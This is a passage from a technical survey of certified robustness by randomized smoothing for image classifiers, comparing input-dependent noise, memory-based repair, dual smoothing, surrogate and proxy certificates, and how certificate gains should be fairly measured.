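In their own design, Súkeník and colleagues increase the noise exponentially with an input's average distance to its 20 nearest training images, because they expect isolated images to lie further from a decision boundary. This average can't change faster than the input moves, so the rule has a known r. With r = 0.01, an image that is ten units further from its neighbours gets about 10 per cent more noise.

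On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, this design certified more than constant noise at σ = 0.12 and 0.25, but generally less at σ = 0.5. The main improvement was at the largest radii, where certified accuracy fell to zero less abruptly. Over eight runs, ordinary accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two kinds of noise. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25, for example, it was 78.0 per cent with varying noise and 79.2 per cent with constant noise. The design was also meant to reduce the differences in accuracy between classes, which smoothing tends to increase, but these hardly changed.

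They also built an artificial dataset to suit the method, with one class in a narrow cone and the data densest near its tip. In two dimensions, with r = 0.2, varying noise raised accuracy from 94.3 to 96.0 per cent. In 400 dimensions they had to reduce r to 0.005, and accuracy was 62.3 per cent with or without varying noise. For ImageNet, numerical errors prevented them from computing the certificate.

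### Storing earlier answers

In *Data-Dependent Randomized Smoothing*, Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues (2020) let σ vary freely and repair the conflicts afterwards. For each input, they adjust σ by gradient ascent on the radius, usually with one noisy copy per step, then run the standard procedure at that σ with 100,000 new copies. In two of their examples, the search moved σ from 0.5 to 0.368 and from 0.25 to 0.423. Súkeník and colleagues consider it implausible that such a noisy search would keep σ within a few per cent throughout a certified ball.

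To make the certificates consistent, the system stores every input with its label and certified ball. When a new input arrives, the system computes its label and ball as usual and compares them with the stored ones. A stored ball with the same label requires no change. If the new input lies inside a stored ball with a different label, the system gives it the stored label and shrinks its ball to fit inside the stored one. If the new input lies outside a differently labeled ball but the two balls overlap, the system keeps the input's label and shrinks its ball until they no longer overlap.

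Stored balls with different labels therefore never overlap, and every later query inside a stored ball gets that ball's label. The network and its memory together form one classifier for which transitivity is valid again, even between balls computed with different noise. The guarantee now comes from the stored records rather than from a property of the smoothed network.

In the slab example, the order of the queries determines whether x′ gets the correct label. If x at z₁ = 2 comes first, the system stores a ball of radius 1.40 around it for the other class. The input x′ at z₁ = 0.7 falls inside this ball, so the system gives x′ the wrong label with a certified radius of 0.10. If x′ comes first, the system stores its correct label with a radius of 0.30. It then also labels x correctly, but with a radius of 1.00 instead of 1.40.

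An attacker could exploit this by choosing which inputs to submit first. In a real attack, the system may also receive only the altered image. It then has no stored ball around the original, so nothing forces the altered image to take the original's label. With constant noise, a certificate for the original protects the altered image even if no one has submitted the original.

Súkeník and colleagues add several practical objections. Restarting the system erases its guarantees, so a camera that controls entry to a building would have to keep the same memory for its working life. Two phones running the same classifier could give different answers within a certified ball unless they constantly exchanged their records. The memory also grows with every query, and the system has to compare each new input with everything in it. Sun and colleagues point out that the system can't process inputs in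 parallel, because each answer can depend on all the earlier ones. Eiras and colleagues, who use the same procedure for ANCER's ellipsoids, suggest faster ways to search the memory but recommend the procedure mainly for offline use.

Lei Wang and colleagues proposed a related scheme in 2021 that divides the input space into regions, each with its own constant σ, and keeps every certified ball inside one region. The system creates the regions as inputs arrive, so its answers also depend on the order of the queries.

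### What the memory-based results measure

For networks trained on plain noise, choosing σ for each input raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 40.1 to 47.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 49.0 to 53.6 per cent on ImageNet. These figures compare the best setting of each method. When Alfarra and colleagues also adapted σ during training, the results rose to 50.4 and 58.4 per cent. The extra computation was modest, increasing the time per image from 1.6 to 1.8 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 109.5 to 136 seconds on ImageNet.

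No two balls with different labels overlapped in these experiments, so the memory never changed a label or a radius. Alfarra and colleagues suggest that images are very far apart compared with the radii that smoothing can certify, and that images close enough for their balls to overlap would probably get the same label. But that distance also means the experiments never tested the repair. The test images were not chosen to attack one another, whereas an attacker would deliberately choose a point inside a ball.

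Súkeník and colleagues illustrate the objection with an example. One could classify CIFAR-10 with almost no noise, assign every image a radius of 4 or 5, and use the memory to keep the prediction constant within that radius. They estimate that balls of that size around the 10,000 test images would not overlap. This method would beat every real one on certified accuracy, although its radii do not depend on the network.

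Alfarra and colleagues reply that arbitrary radii would perform poorly, because large balls would capture later inputs and force wrong labels on them, while small balls would give little robustness. That would be true if enough queries were close together, but it doesn't answer the objection for the published test sets, where no ball captured a later input. The reported gains show that a better σ for each image gives larger standard radii, but not how large a radius a system could guarantee if it chose a new σ for every altered image.

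### Certifying the choice of noise

Dual randomized smoothing, the method of Sun and colleagues, gives that guarantee without storing anything. It uses two smoothed models. The first, called the variance estimator, doesn't classify the image but chooses a noise scale for it from a short list, such as 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0. The estimator is itself smoothed with a fixed noise scale, so the standard formula gives a radius R_σ within which its choice cannot change. The second model classifies the image using the chosen noise, and the standard formula gives a radius R_c for its label. The certified radius of the whole system is

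min(R_σ, R_c).

The proof is short. Write g(x, σ) for the label at x under noise scale σ, and σ(x) for the estimator's choice. Take any x′ closer to x than both radii. Because x′ is within R_σ, the estimator makes the same choice, so σ(x′) = σ(x). Because x′ is within R_c, the label under that fixed scale is also the same. Therefore

g(x′, σ(x′)) = g(x′, σ(x)) = g(x, σ(x)).

In practice, both radii are estimated from samples. If R_c is wrong with probability at most α and R_σ with probability at most β, the combined certificate fails with probability at most α + β, as with the two balls of double transitivity. Sun and colleagues also formalised their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

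They split the usual 0.001 failure probability equally between the two models, which reduces the radius only slightly. With 100,000 noisy copies, σ = 1 and an estimated probability of 0.8, the classifier's radius falls from 0.8277 to 0.8267.

In the slab example, suppose the estimator assigns σ = 2 above z₁ = 1.5 and σ = 0.25 below it. The input x at z₁ = 2 is 0.5 from this boundary, so R_σ is 0.5 and the certified radius falls from 1.40 to 0.5. The certified ball no longer contains x′, which removes the conflict.

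The proof does not assume that the base classifier is the same at every noise scale, so the estimator can also send each image to one of several networks, each trained for a particular scale. In a test with two such networks, Sun and colleagues found that replacing them with stronger ones improved the combined system.

### Why this doesn't contradict the dimension limit

The limit of Súkeník and colleagues applies when a certified ball contains points with different noise scales. In dual smoothing, σ is constant inside each ball, so σ₁/σ₀ is 1 and satisfies every threshold in the table. Outside the ball, σ can double or quadruple. However, as an input approaches a point where the estimator's output switches to a different σ, R_σ falls to zero and so does the certificate, even if every noise scale would give the same label.

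Sun and colleagues avoid the limit because the noise is constant inside the ball. They credit their use of a Lipschitz argument instead of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, but that can't be the reason, since the two arguments give the same standard radius and the proof above works with either.

Dual-smoothing balls can be joined only if their inputs use the same noise scale. All the balls belong to one fixed classifier, so transitivity applies to them. But if their certificates are valid, two balls with different noise scales cannot overlap, because a shared point would have to use both scales at once.

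One could allow overlaps by certifying x under every noise scale on the list. If every scale gives the same label, that label holds within the smallest of the certified radii, whichever scale a nearby point uses. This would need a full set of noisy copies for each scale, and it would fail for images that the classifier recognises only under weak noise. Sun and colleagues don't test this variant.

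### Results of dual smoothing

The main comparison is with Multiscale, a 2024 method by Jongheon Jeong and Jinwoo Shin that applies several fixed noise scales in turn and uses the largest one that certifies the image. On CIFAR-10, dual smoothing achieved higher certified accuracy than Multiscale, with relative gains of 15.6 per cent at radius 0.5 (from 39.2 to 45.3 per cent of images), 20.0 per cent at 0.75 and 15.7 per cent at 1.0.

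The table also includes the fixed noise scales, for which Sun and colleagues used an existing classifier without further training. All figures are certified accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.25 | 86.6 | 57.0 | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 73.5 | 49.5 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed σ = 1.0 | 48.0 | 32.2 | 25.2 | 14.5 | 7.3 | 4.9 |
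| Dual, same classifier | 68.3 | 41.3 | 29.0 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 76.5 | 39.2 | 28.5 | 16.0 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 70.5 | 45.3 | 34.2 | 17.8 | 8.8 | 6.7 |

At every radius in the table, at least one fixed noise scale did better than dual smoothing with the same classifier. After fine-tuning, dual smoothing beat all three fixed scales only at radii 1.75 and 2.0. Its advantage is that one system gives reasonable results at both small and large radii. Someone who cares about a single radius would do better to pick the right fixed σ for it.

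If the best σ for each image were known and needed no certificate, certified accuracy would be at least as high as with the best fixed scale at every radius. The shortfall therefore comes from the estimator's wrong choices and from images whose R_σ is smaller than R_c. Memory-based results leave out the second loss, so they look better than they would if the system also had to certify its choice of noise.

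On ImageNet, dual smoothing's relative gains over Multiscale were 8.6 per cent at radius 0.5, 17.1 per cent at 1.0 and 9.1 per cent at 1.5. At radius 2.0, dual smoothing certified fewer images than Multiscale, 17.0 per cent against 25.2 per cent. A fixed σ of 0.5 again did better than dual smoothing at the three smaller radii, certifying 64.4, 52.4 and 34.8 per cent of images against 60.6, 48.0 and 33.6 per cent, but it certified none at 2.0.

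Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds, about 60 per cent longer than the 14.1 seconds for standard smoothing. Multiscale averaged 20.2 seconds but took up to 42 seconds for some images. Training the estimator requires finding the best σ for each training image, which took 42 hours on 128 GPUs for ImageNet.

When Sun and colleagues added σ = 0.75 to the three noise scales, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell at every radius they reported. Removing σ = 1.0 raised certified accuracy from 41.3 to 48.4 per cent at radius 0.5 but left nothing certified at 1.75. They suggest that a longer list of scales makes the best one harder to predict and the prediction harder to certify. Each extra scale also adds boundaries where the noise scale changes, and inputs near a boundary get a very small certified radius.

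## How should larger certificates be compared, and what do they cost?

Most methods for enlarging a certificate take more computation than the standard method. The extra time could instead be used to draw more noisy copies for the standard method, which also raises the estimated radius and needs no new theory. A fair test therefore compares a new certificate with the standard radius computed in the same time.

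### What the same time would buy

Cullen and colleagues timed their transitivity searches on Tiny-ImageNet, using 1,000 noisy copies for each set of probabilities. The first column of numbers below gives their timings. The other two are calculated for comparison, assuming that time grows in proportion to the number of copies, that 80 per cent of the copies vote for the winning class, and that σ = 1 and α = 0.001.

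| Method | Seconds per image | Copies the standard method could draw | Standard radius from those copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard certificate | 0.12 | 1,000 | 0.70 |
| Single transitivity, "Approximate" | 1.13 | 9,400 | 0.80 |
| Single transitivity, "Full" | 2.87 | 24,000 | 0.81 |
| Double transitivity, "Approximate" | 5.61 | 47,000 | 0.82 |
| Double transitivity, "Full" | 7.95 | 66,000 | 0.82 |

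Plain sampling enlarges the radius by about 14 per cent in the time the fastest search takes, while the average gain reported for transitivity is 5 per cent. It would need only about 1,800 copies to gain 5 per cent. The comparison is rough, because the calculation uses the one-class radius and a single vote share, while the reported average covers many images and uses the two-class radius. But other vote shares give similar or larger gains (see the next table, again with σ = 1 and α = 0.001).

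| Share of votes for the winner | 1,000 copies | 10,000 copies | 100,000 copies | Exact radius at that probability | Gain from 1,000 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 67 per cent |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 14 per cent |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.26 | 1.28 | 10 per cent |
| 0.99 | 1.98 | 2.21 | 2.29 | 2.33 | 12 per cent |
| 0.999 | 2.36 | 2.82 | 3.00 | 3.09 | 20 per cent |
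| 1 | 2.46 | 3.20 | 3.81 | unlimited | 30 per cent |

For moderate vote shares, the shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so ten times as many copies remove about two thirds of it. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses the central limit theorem to derive an approximate formula for the shortfall, assuming that p_A stays a fixed distance away from 1. Near 1 the approximation fails, and the cap from the first section limits the certificate instead. Transitivity can't get past this cap, because the same cap applies to every ball it uses.

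At 100,000 copies and a vote share of 0.8, any amount of further sampling could enlarge the certificate by less than 2 per cent. A method that still enlarged certificates by 5 per cent at that budget would be worth having, because more sampling could not produce the same gain. With 1,000 copies, a 5 per cent gain over the standard radius means little because that baseline is so weak.

### Why average radii mislead

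*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) shows that a useless classifier can have an arbitrarily large average radius. The classifier returns the same label for every input, so its votes are always unanimous. On every image with that label, sampling more noisy copies raises its radius without limit.

They compare the useless classifier with one that gives the right class a probability of 0.9 on every image, with σ = 1 and a test set of two equally common classes. Which one looks more robust by average radius depends only on the number of copies per image. With 50 copies, the useless classifier has the larger average radius, 0.565 against 0.544. With 100 it has the smaller, 0.750 against 0.756. With 200 it leads again, 0.913 against 0.909, and it stays ahead for larger numbers of copies.

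The average also rewards improvement on easy images. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.7σ to the radius, as much as raising it from zero to 0.76. Sun and colleagues exploited this by ignoring hard images when training a CIFAR-10 network. At σ = 0.5 the average radius rose from 0.562 to 0.760, more than with any published training method they compared. Certified accuracy at radius 1.0 rose from 23.7 to 38.9 per cent, so the improvement at large radii was real, but the average did not reflect the drop in ordinary accuracy from 68.7 to 59.3 per cent.

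They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius across noise scales, or the whole distribution of p_A over the test set. The distribution is a good way to compare classifiers, but it can't distinguish two certificates for the same smoothed classifier, because p_A is the same for both. Comparing those certificates requires comparing their formulas.

### Comparing formulas at every class probability

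In *It's Simplex!*, Cullen and colleagues point out that many certificates are σ times a function of p_A and p_B. One can therefore compare two of them without a dataset or network by computing both radii for every possible pair of probabilities. These pairs fill a triangle in which p_A is at least p_B and the two add up to at most 1. Plotting a test set's pairs on the triangle shows which formula gives larger radii for that test set.

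They compared three formulas: the standard one-class radius, an earlier formula based on Rényi divergences, and a new one based on differential privacy, which limits how much a random output can reveal about its input. The one-class formula gave the largest radius when p_A and p_B added up to nearly 1. The Rényi formula did best when p_A was close to 1 and p_B was close to zero. The new formula did best when both were small, which happens when votes are spread over many classes.

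Since no formula was best in every case, they computed all three for each image and kept the largest radius. This takes less than 0.1 seconds per formula once the votes have been counted, and it needs no statistical correction because the formulas share the same confidence bounds. On ImageNet at σ = 1, the best of the three certified a radius above 0.05 for 98 per cent of images, compared with 89 per cent for the one-class radius. At σ = 5, the figures were 91 and 42 per cent.

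These percentages are not certified accuracies. The network classified only 43 per cent of images correctly at σ = 1, and 9 per cent at σ = 5. The percentages either include misclassified images or are shares of the correctly classified ones. If they are shares of the correctly classified images, the gain of 9 points at σ = 1 would be about 4 points of certified accuracy.

### The two-class radius was missing

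The larger problem is that the baseline leaves out the two-class form of the standard radius. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that this form is tighter, but they follow the experiments of Cohen and colleagues, which used the one-class form.

Including the two-class radius would have settled the comparison. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger ball can be certified from p_A and p_B alone, and the other three formulas use nothing else, so the two-class radius is at least as large as theirs at every point of the triangle. With p_A = 0.45 and p_B = 0.20, for example, the one-class formula certifies nothing, the Rényi formula gives about 0.32σ, the differential-privacy formula about 0.35σ, and the two-class formula 0.36σ. With the same confidence bounds, the two-class formula alone would have certified at least the same 98 per cent.

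This also explains why the reported advantage grew with σ. Stronger noise spreads the votes over more classes, and Delattre and colleagues find that the two-class form helps most when the votes are spread this way. The transitivity experiments had already used the two-class radius as their baseline, and in *Position*, Cullen and colleagues describe it as the radius produced by the most effective approach to smoothing certificates.

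*It's Simplex!* also applies its new formula to averaged class probabilities instead of votes, and reports radii up to five times those of the only earlier formula it considers applicable. But the standard two-class radius is also valid for averaged probabilities because, as Cohen and colleagues note, Φ⁻¹ of any smoothed function with values between 0 and 1 has the same limit on its slope as it does for votes.

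Taking the maximum causes no statistical problem, but the underlying bounds are flawed because Cullen and colleagues divide α between only the two leading classes. Delattre and colleagues identified the same mistake in earlier work. Correcting it for all 1,000 ImageNet classes would shrink the two-class radius by only about 0.006σ in the example above, with 100,000 copies.

Taking the best of several certificates can still help when they use different information, such as a measured gradient or a second noise distribution. For this to work, α must be split among the certificates, and they must all apply to the same smoothed classifier.

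### Predicting the probabilities instead of sampling them

At 110 seconds per image, certifying the 50,000 ImageNet validation images takes more than 1,500 hours on one graphics processor. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* points out that smoothing also usually needs a base classifier trained on noisy images, which increases the computation needed for training and lowers accuracy on clean images.

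One way to avoid sampling is to train a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the smoothed probabilities from the clean image. An early version, *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024), did not correct for prediction errors. For about a fifth of test images, its predicted radius was larger than the sampled one, by 27 to 37 per cent on average.

Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) add such a correction in *RRISE*. They first run 10,000 noisy copies of every training image through the base classifier and record the votes. To make the surrogate, they copy the base classifier and retrain its last part to predict those vote shares. They then measure the surrogate's errors on held-out images.

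1. For each of M held-out images, record the surrogate's highest predicted probability, q_A.
2. Sample noisy copies of the image and compute a lower confidence bound on the true probability of the class the surrogate chose. This bound fails with probability β.
3. Subtract the bound from q_A to get the surrogate's error on that image.
4. Sort the errors and let δ be the one in position (M + 1)(1 − γ), rounded up.

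For a new image, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(q_A − δ). If δ is 0.05 and the surrogate predicts q_A = 0.90, then p_A should be at least 0.85, which gives a radius of 0.26 at σ = 0.25. The method is a form of conformal calibration. If the new image comes from the same distribution as the held-out ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank among theirs, so it exceeds δ with probability at most γ. The total failure probability is at most β + γ.

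On four image datasets, the share of test images that the surrogate method classified correctly and certified at any positive radius was within 0.84 percentage points of the share for sampling with 10,000 noisy copies of each image. On CIFAR-10, the shares were 70.3 per cent with the surrogate and 70.9 per cent with sampling. Each certificate took one run of the surrogate. Including the computation needed to prepare the surrogate, the method used less computation in total than sampling after 50,000 to 100,000 images.

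However, the main comparison allows a total failure probability of 0.25, which is 250 times the usual 0.001. Park and colleagues fairly allow the sampling baseline the same probability, but the baseline then no longer needs 10,000 copies. At this failure probability, the radius is 0.73σ if 80 of 100 copies agree and 0.83σ if 8,000 of 10,000 do. Compared with a baseline of 500 copies, the smallest number they tested, the CIFAR-10 surrogate would save computation overall only after about a million images, unless its training targets also took less computation to produce.

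A stricter level is hard to reach. The strictest level they tried was 0.01, and with 1,000 held-out images γ can't go below about 0.001, because δ would then have to exceed every observed error.

### On average, or for each input

The two kinds of guarantee differ in more than their limits on the probability of failure. In standard smoothing, the limit of 0.001 holds for every input, because only the random noise can cause a failure. Anyone who needs more certainty about one image can draw more noisy copies of it.

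A conformal guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over inputs. With a failure level of 5 per cent, up to 500 of 10,000 images may get a wrong certificate, so every certificate in a class that makes up 2 per cent of the images could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. Rerunning the surrogate doesn't help, because it makes the same error on the same image each time. An attacker who can choose which image to submit could look for images with wrong certificates.

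Another gap in RRISE is that its certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, but the system returns the surrogate's label. The calibration makes it likely that the two agree on an unaltered image. If an attacker alters the image, the system runs the surrogate on the altered version, with no guarantee that the surrogate's label stays the same. The calibration doesn't cover the altered image, which is no longer a random draw from the original distribution. RRISE can therefore estimate how robust the smoothed classifier is on ordinary images, but that estimate doesn't apply to the fast surrogate.

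### Proxy certificates

*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, by Soroush Zargarbashi and colleagues, deals with altered images directly. It replaces the certificate at one fixed radius r with a test that takes little compute, called the proxy. The proxy adds noise to the image once, runs the network, and accepts the label if the network's score for that label exceeds a threshold λ.

To set λ, they run the standard certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. The proxy can make a dangerous mistake only on images that the standard certificate fails to certify, so they pick the lowest threshold at which it rarely approves those. An attacker could try to raise the approval rate, but the proxy sees only a noisy copy, so the half-space bound from the first section limits the increase. To keep false approvals below α after any change of length r, it is enough to keep them below

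Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ)

on clean images. With α = 0.05, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14, this is 2.7 per cent. The attacker may choose any change of that length, but not the original image or the noise.

The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with σ = 0.5. The label comes from a vote over 50 noisy copies, so the proxy needs 51 runs of the network in total, compared with 2,000 for the standard certificate.

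| Radius | Certified accuracy, standard | Certified accuracy, proxy | Images approved by the proxy but not by the standard certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 56.1 per cent | 48.5 per cent | 2.3 per cent |
| 0.25 | 53.6 per cent | 41.7 per cent | 1.3 per cent |
| 0.50 | 47.6 per cent | 28.0 per cent | 0.3 per cent |

The proxy loses more at larger radii because the permitted rate of wrong approvals on clean images falls quickly. At r = 0.5 the rate is 0.4 per cent, so with 500 calibration images the proxy may wrongly approve only one. At r = 0.75 it is 0.08 per cent, and certifying anything would take about 1,200 images. Calibrating with thousands of noisy copies per image takes more computation but reaches that radius with fewer images.

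The 5 per cent limit on false approvals is a share of all inputs, not of the approved ones. At r = 0.5 the proxy approved 29 per cent of images, so the guarantee alone would allow about one in six approvals to be false, though the observed rate was far lower. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using the method where occasional errors are tolerable, such as auditing large datasets or choosing which inputs should get the full certificate.

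They also test a combined system that runs the standard certificate whenever the proxy refuses. At r = 0.14, it needed 829 runs per image, making it 2.4 times faster, and approved 72.4 per cent of images instead of 70.1. The extra 2.3 per cent are exactly the images that the standard certificate had refused, so they don't show that the certificate is better.

### Rules for a fair comparison

| Keep the same | What can go wrong otherwise |
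|---|---|
| Base model | Better training raises p_A and enlarges the radius under any formula. |
| Noise scale σ | A larger σ raises the cap on the radius and lowers accuracy. If σ varies between inputs, the certificate must cover that choice. |
| Sample budget | A search uses many more noisy copies than one standard certificate. Ten times as many copies can enlarge the standard radius by 10 per cent or more. |
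| Failure probability | Several bounds or search points can add up to more than α, and a 5 per cent failure rate averaged over inputs is much weaker than 0.1 per cent for each input. |
| Perturbation set | A radius that covers only valid images, or a certified volume, doesn't measure the same protection as an ℓ2 ball. |
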